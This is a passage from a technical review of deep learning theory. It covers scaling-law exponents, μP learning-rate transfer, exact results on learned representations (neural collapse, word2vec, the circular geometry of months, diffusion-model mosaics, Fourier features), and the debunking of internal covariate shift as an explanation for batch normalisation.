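Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that the exponent depends on d, the number of independent ways in which the data vary. With D examples, the typical distance between neighbouring examples shrinks as D^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes four times the data when d is 2 and 1,024 times when d is 10. If a network fills the gaps between examples with roughly straight lines, its error is proportional to the square of the distance. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls as D^(−4/d). The exponent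 is then 0.4 when d is 10 and 0.1 when d is 40.

*On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) calls this theory "simple and convincing" but treats its result as a lower bound on the exponent. Another difficulty is that researchers cannot count the dimensions of text directly, so they have to estimate d from the activity of a trained network.

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network learns many separate skills, starting with the most common. Suppose the k-th most common skill is useful in proportion to k^(−(1+a)). A network that has learned n skills still loses something on all the rest, and these losses add up to an amount proportional to n^(−a). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so α equals a. If a network needs to see each skill a fixed number of times, n grows only as D^(1/(1+a)), so

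β = α/(1 + α)

Under this relation, Hoffmann's α of 0.339 implies a β of 0.253, fairly close to the published 0.285. The corrected α of 0.348 implies 0.258, but the corrected β is 0.366, about five standard errors higher. The mistake in the original fit therefore made this simple version of the theory look better than it is. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) solves a more detailed model in which features have different frequencies. That model also gives a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, which the corrected fit does not support.

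### Predicting an exponent from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt at the decisive test so far. It predicts how quickly loss falls with the amount of data when the model is large enough not to limit performance. The idea is that training on more text lets a network use words further back in the text.

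The calculation uses two properties of the text. The first is that the strength of the correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−c). The second is that the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, exceeds some minimum by an amount that falls roughly as n^(−γ).

In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P. A network can detect a real correlation at distance n only if it is stronger than this, which requires P to be at least about n^(2c). The furthest distance it can use is therefore about P^(1/(2c)). If the network quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the reducible loss falls as

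P^(−γ/(2c))

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They found c by counting pairs of tokens. They could not find γ by counting because there are too many possible passages. Their vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows about 550 billion sequences of just three tokens. To find γ, they trained transformers and measured how the loss depended on the number of preceding tokens.

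| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| c, for correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ, for uncertainty | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2c) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured exponent, first 5 points of the curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured exponent, longest stretch fitted | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 points) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 points) |

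For TinyStories, the network needs about 3.4 times as much text to double the distance it can use, and this lowers the reducible loss by about 20%.

The predictions are close, but the agreement for TinyStories gets worse as the fit includes larger datasets, with the midpoint of the measured range falling from 0.186 to 0.162. This is partly expected, because the formula stops applying once the usable distance approaches the longest passage the model can process. It also means that the quality of the match depends on the largest dataset included in the fit.

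The theory also passed a test that does not depend on a single slope. Cagnetta and colleagues plotted a separate learning curve for each number of preceding tokens. The curves were very different, but they fell onto a single curve when rescaled by the amounts that c and γ predict, much as radiation measurements do under Wien's law. The exception was an architecture modelled on Meta's LLaMA, whose curves matched best when c was between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. A value of 0.65 would imply an exponent of 0.25, yet the loss of these models was still compatible with 0.185, and nobody has explained the discrepancy.

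The researchers derived the exponent from c and γ, neither of which they fitted to the learning curve being predicted. But measuring γ required a network trained on the largest dataset, so an engineer could not have used the method to avoid training that network. The researchers also had to choose which distances to include. For WikiText, they estimated c from distances up to 32, because the correlations fall at a different rate beyond that, and their main estimate of γ rests on only three points.

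The theory does not predict the coefficient in front of the power law, so it gives how fast loss falls but not the loss itself. The tests were also small in scale. The GPT-2-style models had 98 million to 600 million parameters and could use only a few dozen preceding tokens, whereas commercial models train on trillions of tokens and read passages of over 100,000 tokens.

### Whether the exponents depend on the data

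Simon and colleagues write that the observed exponents do not seem to be simple fractions. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that they are, and that they hardly depend on the data. Their formula for a transformer with width m and depth ℓ, trained on D tokens, is

L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

The width term comes from interference between features in superposition. The depth term comes from averaging, because each layer makes a similar small correction and the layers' errors partly cancel. The data term comes from the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. For a probability to approach one, the scores have to keep growing, but the gradient that drives this growth weakens as they grow. In this account, the details of the data change only the coefficients.

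The formula fits several families of models. It gives an exponent of one third for model size when engineers balance width and depth, and the corrected Chinchilla exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are both within two standard errors of that value. But Liu and Gore knew roughly what exponents to expect, and the theory did not determine all of them. Their analysis of depth allowed an exponent of either 1 or 3, and they chose 1 because real networks seemed to behave that way.

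Cagnetta and colleagues measured exponents between about 0.13 and 0.20, much lower than one third. The ranges for the first five points on TinyStories and WikiText do not overlap, which suggests that the data do matter. However, the team appears to have fitted the loss without first subtracting an irreducible part, which can change an exponent a great deal. For example, the corrected Chinchilla formula has an exponent of 0.35. With unlimited data, it gives a loss of 3.59 at 10 million parameters and 2.17 at a billion, but a simple power law through those two values has an exponent of 0.11. The training conditions also differed, since Liu and Gore assume that every training step uses new text, while Cagnetta's team trained on limited amounts of text. A fairer comparison would use the same training procedure and fitting method on datasets with very different values of γ/(2c).

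Other recent attempts cover simpler cases or fit worse. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives how loss depends on width and word frequencies, and reports a close match on two collections of real text. Its model predicts each token from only the one before it, and the embeddings are random, so it learns no features. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), which presents its result as an answer to the question posed by Simon's team, proves an upper bound on loss with exponents of one half for both model size and data. The paper describes this bound as consistent with experiments, but a loss that falls as N^(−0.35) would eventually exceed it, because N^(−1/2) falls faster. Either the proof's assumptions fail for real models, or the measured exponents will rise at larger scales.

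### Carrying a learning rate from small models to large ones

Theory has helped more with choosing settings. The best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider. *Maximal update parameterisation*, or μP, is a set of rules for scaling the starting weights and learning rates so that the best setting for a narrow network also works for a wide one.

The main rule follows from a calculation about a single neuron. Suppose it receives signals h₁ to hₙ from the n neurons in the layer below and computes

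z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

where each signal has a typical size of 1. Engineers give the weights random starting values of about 1/√n. The terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows only as √n, and z is about 1 at any width.

Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, initially moves each weight by about the learning rate η, however large or small the weight's gradient is. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the signal the weight multiplies, so all the changes push z in the same direction, and together they change it by about ηn, where n is the width. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step changes z by about 1 when the width is 1,000 and by about 10 when it is 10,000. To keep the change the same at every width, the engineer has to make the learning rate proportional to 1/n.

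The same reasoning gives different rules for the first and last layers. The number of inputs to the network does not grow with its width, so the first layer's learning rate stays the same. The last layer's weights have to start at about 1/n instead of 1/√n, because training aligns the signals with those weights, so the signals no longer cancel. The name refers to how every layer then learns as fast as it can without its activity growing out of control as the network widens.

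Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed in 2021 that every workable way of scaling these quantities leads to either lazy or rich training in the limit of infinite width, and that μP gives the rich kind. In 2022, Yang and colleagues tested the rules on transformers of different widths. The best learning rate fell as the models got wider under the usual scaling but, as Simon and colleagues describe, stayed nearly constant under μP.

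Yang's team also tuned the settings of a 40-million-parameter model and used them to train one with 6.7 billion parameters. The larger model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as training the larger model. This comparison is weaker evidence for the theory than the constant learning rate, because GPT-3's engineers may have tuned their model less carefully.

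### Why the learning rate transfers

The theory of μP describes infinitely wide networks. Tuning on narrow networks works only if the best learning rate levels off at a smaller width than the loss does. Otherwise, an engineer would have to tune a model almost as large as the final one.

Soufiane Hayou proved in 2025 that the best learning rate under μP approaches a fixed, non-zero value as width grows, but only for deep linear networks. The same year, Ghosh and colleagues showed that μP does not guarantee rapid transfer by constructing artificial problems in which tuning a small model was no better than tuning the large one directly. For real networks, they conjecture that one part of learning is nearly the same at every width and determines the best learning rate, while another part improves with width but hardly affects that rate. Simon and colleagues regard this work as a step towards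 an explanation.

Other researchers have challenged the assumption that all the changes push z in the same direction. If the changes were unrelated to the signals, they would mostly cancel, and the learning rate would need to fall only as 1/√n. An engineer going from a width of 1,000 to 10,000 would then divide the learning rate by about 3 instead of 10. In 2024, Everett and colleagues trained tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion parameters and found that the best rule was often one that earlier theory would have excluded. They got learning rates to transfer with every way of scaling they tried. The usual scaling, with a separate learning rate for each layer, did better than μP.

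Kosson and colleagues reported in 2025 that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training in realistic language models. After that, it is mainly weight decay that keeps learning similar across widths. They suggest that μP helps mainly by keeping the learning rate low at first, and that engineers could largely replace it with a longer warm-up. If they are right, μP gave accurate predictions partly for the wrong reason. It could then fail unexpectedly when an engineer changes the weight decay, which is not part of its derivation.

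*Quick Paper Review* claims that researchers could have found the rules by experiment or from simple toy models. In the comments, the reviewer says that a model of multi-layered linear networks gives much of μP, and recalls that Yang used one himself. The calculation for a single neuron supports this, since it needs no advanced mathematics. But Simon and colleagues count deep linear networks as part of learning mechanics, so the reviewer is really arguing that the more elaborate theory was unnecessary. That theory did establish that there are only two kinds of limit, which a single toy model could not have done.

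Everett's team found better rules by testing many combinations, but this only partly supports the case for experiment, because they began with the calculation and relaxed one of its assumptions. Without the calculation, they would have had little idea which layers to treat differently.

### How much error engineers can tolerate

If a theory's exponent for the reducible loss is off by 0.02, its forecast will be off by about 20% after a 10,000-fold extrapolation, because 10,000^0.02 is 1.20. Over the same extrapolation, the uncertainty in Cagnetta's prediction corresponds to an error of about 13% for TinyStories and about 26% for WikiText.

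For a model like Chinchilla, a 20% error in the reducible loss amounts to only about 0.03 in the loss. But the reducible loss of a well-balanced model falls slowly with computation, as the computation to the power −0.18 in the corrected formula. A company that misjudges the reducible loss by 20% therefore misjudges the computation it needs by a factor of about 2.8.

Settings usually require less precision. Near the best learning rate, the graph of loss against learning rate is almost flat, so a small error barely raises the loss. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found in 2024 that a wide range of learning rates and batch sizes gave a loss within 0.25% of the best, or within 0.005 if the best loss is 2.

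Suppose, as an invented example, that missing the best learning rate by a factor of two raises the loss by 0.01, and that this increase grows as the square of the logarithm of the miss. Missing by a factor of four would then raise the loss by 0.04, but missing by 20% would raise it by only 0.0007, too little to notice between repeated runs. Over a 10,000-fold increase in scale, an exponent that is wrong by 0.02 shifts a prediction by about 20%, which would be a serious problem in a forecast of the loss but almost irrelevant in a rule for the learning rate.

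This tolerance has limits. When a network becomes 64 times wider, a learning rate proportional to 1/n falls by a factor of 64, while one proportional to 1/√n falls by a factor of 8. In the invented example, choosing the wrong rule would raise the loss by about 0.09. To stay within a factor of two of the best learning rate, the theory has to give the exponent to within about 0.17. In practice, overshooting the best learning rate is also riskier than undershooting it, because a rate that is much too high can make training diverge.

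Similarly large errors in choosing a model's shape raise the loss only slightly. Liu and Gore calculate that the best ratio of width to depth for Chinchilla-type models is about 64, but that any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%.

Small departures from the best balance between parameters and data also add little loss. According to the corrected formula, a company with Chinchilla's budget that followed the mistaken advice to use 70 tokens per parameter would have ended up with only about 3% more reducible loss. Eliminating that extra loss would take about 17% more computation, though the resulting model would be smaller and need less computation to run. Kaplan's rule would have wasted far more. A company that started with a well-balanced model 100 times smaller than Chinchilla and followed that rule through a 10,000-fold increase in computation would end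 up with about 29% more reducible loss than necessary. It could have reached the same loss with about a quarter of the computation.

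## How accurately theory predicts what networks learn

Most of what researchers know about a network's representations is qualitative, but they also know a few exact relations. They found some by measuring trained networks and derived others by calculation, including one that predicts the individual images a network will produce.

### How a classifier arranges its classes

In 2020, Vardan Papyan and colleagues reported a pattern called *neural collapse* in the last hidden layer of classifiers. As Simon and colleagues describe it, the representations of each class cluster tightly around their average by the end of training. The averages form a *regular simplex*, in which each is equally far from all the others. With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle, and with four, they form a regular tetrahedron.

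This is a point prediction with no adjustable constants. Suppose there are C classes, and draw an arrow of length 1 from the centre of the simplex towards each class average. The arrows cancel out, so the squared length of their sum is zero:

C + C(C − 1) cos φ = 0

where φ is the angle between any two arrows. It follows that

cos φ = −1/(C − 1)

The angle is 120 degrees for 3 classes, about 96 degrees for 10 and just over 90 degrees for 1,000. The squared length of the arrows' sum can't be negative, so no other arrangement of C such arrows has a lower average cosine between pairs. In this sense, the classes are as far apart as possible. Theorists later explained why training with cross-entropy loss and a little weight decay favours this arrangement.

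The law holds whatever the classes are, so it reveals little about what the network has learned. In a perfect simplex, the network's average representation of a dog is exactly as far from that of a cat as from that of a lorry. If the network has learned that dogs resemble cats, the evidence must be in earlier layers or in small departures from the law. Simon and colleagues note that the classes become more separate from layer to layer, often in a regular way, but the model they cite reproduces only the qualitative features of this process.

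The law also can't apply unchanged to language models, because a simplex of C points needs C − 1 dimensions. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 256,000, but its internal representations have only 2,304 dimensions.

### What the first layer responds to

An *ansatz* is an educated guess at the form of an answer. The *neural feature ansatz*, which Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested in work published in 2024, concerns the matrix W of weights in a network's first layer. After training,

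WᵀW ∝ average of (∇f)(∇f)ᵀ

where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input, and the average is over the data. The left side describes how strongly the first layer responds to each direction in the input. The right side describes how strongly the output responds. If only one of 1,000 directions affects the output, the rule predicts that the first layer ignores the other 999.

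Simon and colleagues call the rule "heuristic and inexact", though it is often very good at finding the directions to which the first layer responds most. In a deep linear network, for example, the rule can find the right directions but get their relative sizes wrong. Suppose a network with one hidden layer has learned two modes of strengths 4 and 1, and each passes through a weight a in the first layer and b in the second. Training with very small steps leaves a² − b² unchanged, so if both weights start close to zero, they stay almost equal. The strength of a mode is ab, so a² is 4 for the stronger mode and 1 for the weaker. The gradient along each mode is also ab, and its square is 16 for the stronger mode and 1 for the weaker. The rule therefore predicts a ratio of 16, while the true ratio is 4.

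It is an exact law that a² − b² stays constant. Like conservation laws in physics, it follows from a symmetry, which here is that doubling a and halving b does not change the output. Simon and colleagues say that many nonlinear networks have similar laws, and that training with random batches breaks them slightly, in predictable ways. Theorists can only partly explain the ansatz.

### Word vectors calculated from word counts

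The ansatz relates one property of a trained network to another, so nobody can use it before training. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) calculates representations directly from the statistics of text.

Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a vector, which is a list of numbers. Training pulls together the vectors of words that often appear near each other and pushes unrelated ones apart. Although nobody programmed the method to do this, the resulting vectors can be used to complete analogies, because the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between those for "king" and "queen".

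To make the problem solvable, the researchers replaced the loss with a polynomial that matches it when the vectors are small. They also restricted how much weight each pair of words could have. With these changes, training makes the products of the word vectors match a table M as closely as possible, and its entry for words i and j is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢ is the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j appear near each other. The entry is 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they appear together three times as often, and −2 if they never do. An older theory used the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ), which is minus infinity for words that never appear near each other. Fitting a table of these logarithms by least squares gives too much weight to rare pairs and produces worse vectors.

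In this solution, the network learns the eigenvectors of M one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalue. Progress on each one follows the S-shaped curve that Saxe and colleagues found for deep linear networks, and the learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the eigenvalue. Unlike their solution, this one works for text with any statistics and requires only that the starting weights be very small.

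Karkada and colleagues trained the simplified model on two billion tokens of Wikipedia and compared it with word2vec. The two did about equally well on standard tests, and the researchers describe the match in the course of learning as "good" but "qualitative". So the theory is exact for the simplified model and approximate for word2vec, the method people used. With a less convenient weighting of the word pairs, there is generally no known formula for the solution.

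They also report that each of the strongest directions corresponds to a recognisable topic. The theory gives the direction, but a person has to label it by looking at the words along it.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies similar ideas to models that predict the next word and also finds that concepts emerge as principal components of the training statistics. It notes that the known exact solutions for how training proceeds assume a squared-error loss, whereas language models normally use cross-entropy.

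### Why the months form a circle

Interpretability researchers had noticed that language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a rippled curve, and that weighted sums of a model's activity give a city's latitude and longitude. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives all three patterns from one property of text. In the case of months, how often two of them appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March appear together about as often as June and August.

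In the part of M that covers the months, each row is then the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are waves. The slowest pair, a cosine and a sine that each go through one cycle a year, has the largest eigenvalue when nearby months appear together most often. If this pair gives a month's two main coordinates, month number m sits at an angle of 30m degrees on a circle.

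Faster waves add the ripples. Suppose the entries of M shrink exponentially as the gap between months grows, by a factor of about 2.7 for every σ half-years. For a large number of evenly spaced words, the amplitude of the wave with n cycles a year is proportional to

1/√(1 + (πnσ)²)

If σ is 0.5, or three months, the second wave has 56% of the amplitude of the first, and the third has 39%.

Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from word counts in Wikipedia, not from the vectors whose shape they wanted to predict. The formula gave the right frequencies and relative amplitudes for word vectors trained on 2.7 billion words, and the representations inside Gemma 2 2B had similar shapes. They show the comparisons in graphs but don't report an overall error. The predicted absolute size was usually wrong. They traced this to the theory's assumption that M has no negative eigenvalues, when in real text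 roughly half of them are negative.

Other failures also have identifiable causes. "May" is out of place among the word vectors because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when they calculated the main directions. The curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers far more than other periods. Gemma splits years into separate digits, so it represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 similarly. Its strongest direction for American states separated one-token names from two-token names such as New York, and the researchers omitted that direction from their comparison. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results. A stricter test would list the ambiguous or unusual words in advance and predict which ones will deviate from the expected pattern.

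The theory also predicted how accurately dates can be read from the vectors. If someone calculates the year as a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates along the r strongest directions, the squared error should fall roughly as 1/r. The error for the years 1900 to 2020 fell at about this rate on the examples used to choose the weights.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers removed the apparent cause of the circle by changing the table so that months appeared together only as often as chance would predict. This altered 144 of its 625 million entries. Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle, in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In a much smaller table, adding ten strongly seasonal words to the months restored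 the order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not. Mathematically, the eigenvalues for the seasons grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing a fixed number of entries hardly affects the circle when the vocabulary is large.

This is probably the clearest case of a qualitative discovery in interpretability becoming something theorists can calculate. It helps that months, years and places have natural coordinates, so a theorist can write down the distances between them. Karkada and colleagues say that it remains unexplained how hierarchical concepts, such as animals divided into dogs and cats, are arranged. Their theory also gives each word one fixed vector, whereas a language model adjusts its representation to the context. The theory therefore doesn't cover how the circle in Gemma becomes more regular from layer to layer when a prompt makes clear that "May"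 is a month. Unlike months, a concept such as deception has no natural coordinates or fixed list of words.

### Predicting individual images

A *diffusion model* generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. In training, it receives images with noise added and learns to estimate the noise.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, started from a puzzle. A model that learned this task perfectly would only reproduce its training images. At each step, it would work out which training image the noisy picture probably came from. If x is the noisy picture, s is the noise level, and yᵢ is a training image faded by the right amount, the probability of that image is proportional to

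exp(−|x − yᵢ|²/(2s²))

The model would then move the picture towards each training image in proportion to that image's probability. If the squared distances to two images are 100 and 110, the two are almost equally probable at a noise level of 10, but the nearer one is about 150 times as probable at a noise level of 1. Moving the picture towards the nearer image makes that image even more probable, so the picture soon becomes a copy of it.

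Real diffusion models often produce original images. Kamb and Ganguli attributed this to two limitations of *convolutional* networks, a common architecture for images. Such a network calculates the change to each pixel from a small patch around it, and applies the same rule at every position. They derived how the best possible network with these limitations would behave. It would estimate each pixel separately, by comparing the patch around it with patches from every position in the training images. The finished image is a mosaic in which each pixel matches the centre of the most similar training patch.

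Their simplest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. Every generated pixel must then be black or white and match the majority colour of the patch around it. Stripes two pixels wide satisfy this rule because six of the nine pixels in each patch match the central one, but stripes one pixel wide don't because only three match. The number of possible images therefore grows exponentially with image size, although the training set contains only two.

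To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the two resulting images. They measured agreement by r², the share of the variation in one image that the other accounts for. The table gives the median over many images. ResNets and UNets are two types of convolutional network. *Self-attention* lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly.

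| Network | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| UNet | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| UNet with self-attention | Not reported | Not reported | 0.77 | Not reported |

The abstract gives a best value of 0.95 for CIFAR-10, higher than the 0.90 that the main results give for each convolutional network. Both figures are very high for predictions of individual images, but at 0.90 the unexplained part of a pixel's value is still typically about a third as large as the variation between pixels.

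The value of 0.77 is harder to judge, because two images that start from the same noise tend to have something in common. The theory of perfect memorisation, which is wrong about how these models work, still scored 0.48 on the same network. The mosaic theory accounts for a little over half of the variation that the memorisation theory leaves unexplained. Kamb and Ganguli found that the network with self-attention often produced a recognisable object where the formula produced an incoherent mosaic with similar colours and shapes, so the theory was missing much of what makes an image recognisable.

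The formula also depends partly on the networks it describes, because Kamb and Ganguli had to measure the size of the patches from trained networks. The patches start large and shrink to less than about 5 pixels across near the end. For the UNet trained on faces, they also used a different version of the formula, in which each patch stays in its original position, because it matched better. They point out that a UNet can use the whole image to compute each pixel, and so can determine the pixel's position, whereas their ResNet can't. But UNets trained on the other datasets matched the first version better, so nobody could have chosen the right version from the architecture alone.

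The theory explains the networks' mistakes as well as their successes. Diffusion models are known for drawing the wrong number of fingers or limbs, and the networks trained on clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs. The formula often produced the same faulty trousers from the same noise. When the patches are only a few pixels wide, two distant parts of the image can both turn into legs because each is generated without information about the other. An experimenter could have guessed this explanation without the formula, but would have had much less reason to believe it.

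*Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) acknowledges that the agreement is close but calls for a simpler theory in which the training data enter through a few parameters. The existing formula uses all the data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 1,024 pixels each, so every step compares the patch around each pixel with up to 51 million patches from the training images. Kamb and Ganguli's theory is precise and makes the mechanism clear, but unlike a scaling law, it doesn't compress the data into a few constants. It also describes what an ideal network of this kind would learn, but doesn't predict how long a real one takes to learn it.

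### How networks add on a clock

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned modular addition and found that it represents numbers as waves, or *Fourier features*.

A clock with 12 hours shows how this works. Represent each hour by an angle, at 30 degrees an hour. To add 9 and 5, add 270 degrees and 150 degrees to get 420, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. A network does this with products of cosines and sines, since

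cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

The network can then score each possible answer by the cosine of its distance from the correct angle. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, so a small error could change the result. A second wave, which goes round five times in 12 hours, gives those neighbours a score of −0.87. When the network adds the two scores, the right answer gets 2 and no other answer gets more than 1.

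Taking a network apart shows that it uses waves, but doesn't explain why it learned them instead of memorising a table of sums. Theorists then derived the waves in simpler networks. Later in 2023, Depen Morwani and colleagues found that, among all networks with weights of a given overall size, the one that separates right answers from wrong ones by the widest margin uses Fourier features. The framework that Kunin described to Imbue, published in 2025, also gives the order in which the waves appear, strongest first.

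The derivations explain why the waves occur, give conditions under which they should appear, and predict how training should proceed. But they came after the original discovery and rely on simplified networks. Simon and colleagues say that solvable models of this kind each capture part of nonlinear learning, and that no general framework yet connects them.

The waves in modular addition come from the arithmetic, while the similar waves in the circle of months come from the statistics of text. A language model could represent the months in a circle without using the circle to work out which month comes five months after November. In 2026, Feucht and colleagues reported that Llama, a language model from Meta, uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. A theory can therefore be correct about a representation without explaining how the model computes with it.

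### Whether large models learn the same representations

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that as language models improve, their representations become more like those of vision models. They suggested that large models are converging on a shared representation of the world. Two years later, Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

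An invented example shows how two reasonable measures can disagree. Suppose two networks each place six things on a line.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Car | Van | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 101 | 103 |
| Network B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 100 | 103 | 101 |

We can compare the two networks by calculating the distance between every pair of items in each network and correlating the two sets of distances, which gives a correlation of 0.999. We can also count how many items have the same nearest neighbour in both networks. The cat's nearest neighbour is the dog in network A but the fox in network B, and the other five items also have different neighbours, so the agreement is zero. Both results are exact. They differ because the correlation depends almost entirely on the gap between animals and vehicles, while the neighbour count depends only on how items are arranged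 within each group.

The networks are therefore similar in their broad categories but not in their details. Researchers also need to know what unrelated networks would score. If each of 1,000 images has 10 nearest neighbours, two random arrangements will share about 1% of these neighbours, so an overlap of 5% would be small but well above chance. Other measures have different baselines, as Kamb and Ganguli's score of 0.48 for the wrong theory shows.

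Networks' outputs are easier to compare than their neurons. Simon and colleagues describe an experiment in which diffusion models with different architectures, including UNets and transformers, produced nearly identical images from the same noise. Researchers can compare such images pixel by pixel, but to compare neurons they must first decide which neurons in one network correspond to which in the other.

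A prediction derived from theory can also help by specifying what should be similar across models. The theory of the months predicts a circle in any model that captures the same statistics, and researchers can look for that circle in each model separately. If they find it, the theory would explain why the models agree, though only for the names of the months. Simon and colleagues cite this work as evidence that similar representations may come from structure in the data. Their list of the field's open problems includes the range of conditions under which representations converge.

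### What counts as a feature

The disagreement over similarity is related to a more basic one about what a feature is. Simon and colleagues say that even the definition of feature learning is much debated. Everyone accepts that feature learning requires, at minimum, that the network's internal activity for a given example change from what it was at the start of training. This change is easy to measure and enough to distinguish rich from lazy training, but it doesn't identify any particular feature.

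Theorists usually avoid the problem by choosing a definition of "feature" that suits their equations. In the theory of word2vec, features are the main directions along which the word vectors vary. In the neural feature ansatz, they are the directions in the input that most affect the output, and in modular addition, they are waves. Each definition allows exact statements, but none quite matches what an interpretability researcher means by a feature, which is a property that a person would recognise, such as floppy ears.

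Interpretability researchers often do dictionary learning with an auxiliary network called a *sparse autoencoder*. They can measure to several decimal places how well the candidate features it finds reproduce the model's original activity. But *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a paper on how language models learn to produce words, cites Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose's finding that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. If two sets of candidates reproduce the activity equally well, that measurement can't show which set contains the model's real features, or whether the model has a unique set.

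The circle of months raises the same question in a case where theorists can predict the geometry. A researcher could call the circle one feature, the time of year, or count the cosine and the sine as two features if a feature is defined as a single direction. Someone looking for a detector for each month would expect twelve. The definition would matter to an engineer who wanted to remove the model's information about the time of year. Deleting only the cosine direction would flatten the circle onto a line, where January and May would coincide but January and July would still be far apart.

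## What measurement did to verbal explanations of deep learning

Verbal explanations of training often name a cause without saying how to measure it. Three such explanations became very popular. The first was that batch normalisation, a common technique for speeding up training, works by keeping each layer's inputs stable. The second was that networks generalise better when they settle in flat parts of the loss, and the third was that they generalise because they discard information about their inputs. Researchers have since tried to measure all three causes, and none of the explanations has survived in its original form.

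### Internal covariate shift

For each neuron, batch normalisation takes the values computed for the examples in the current batch, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned number, γ, and adds another, β, so the values can still have a different average and spread.

Suppose a neuron computes 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four examples. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the layers below changed so that the neuron computed 4, 8, 12 and 16 instead, the normalised values would stay the same.

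Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) reported in *Batch Normalization* that their technique let an image classifier reach the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. They reasoned that each layer has to keep readjusting because its inputs, the outputs of the layers below, change at every step. They called this change in the distribution of a network's activity *internal covariate shift*, and said that batch normalisation speeds up training by reducing it.

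The faster training showed that batch normalization worked but not why, since any rival explanation would have to account for the same result. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, used internal covariate shift as an example of speculation that readers mistake for explanation. They pointed out that Ioffe and Szegedy never said how to measure the change in a distribution, so their claim was too vague to be true or false. Yet other researchers had repeated it as a well-known fact.

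In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the claim by making the inputs unstable. They trained an image classifier that reached 83% accuracy with batch normalisation and 80% without it. They then trained a version with random noise added straight after each normalisation, and changed the average and spread of the noise at every step. This network's signals were less stable than those in the network without normalisation, but it trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation.

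This is strong but not conclusive evidence against the original explanation. The same noise stopped the network without normalisation from training at all, so instability can be harmful. The next normalisation step also removes any part of the noise that shifts every example in the batch equally. A defender of Ioffe and Szegedy could therefore argue that batch normalisation protects a network from shifts rather than preventing them, but that would differ from the original explanation.

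Santurkar and colleagues also proposed a gradient-based definition of internal covariate shift. They calculated the gradient for one layer's weights, updated all the layers before it, and calculated the gradient again. The size of the difference between the two gradients measures how much those updates changed the layer's task.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its loss is ½(ab − 1)². If both weights are 0.5, the gradient for b is a(ab − 1), or −0.375. Updating only a, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises it to 0.5375 and changes the gradient for b to −0.393. The internal covariate shift is the difference, 0.018.

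By this definition, networks with batch normalisation often had more internal covariate shift than networks without it. The contrast was greatest in a 25-layer linear network, which had almost no shift without normalisation. With normalisation, its gradients before and after the update were almost unrelated, yet it trained much better.

### The explanation that replaced it

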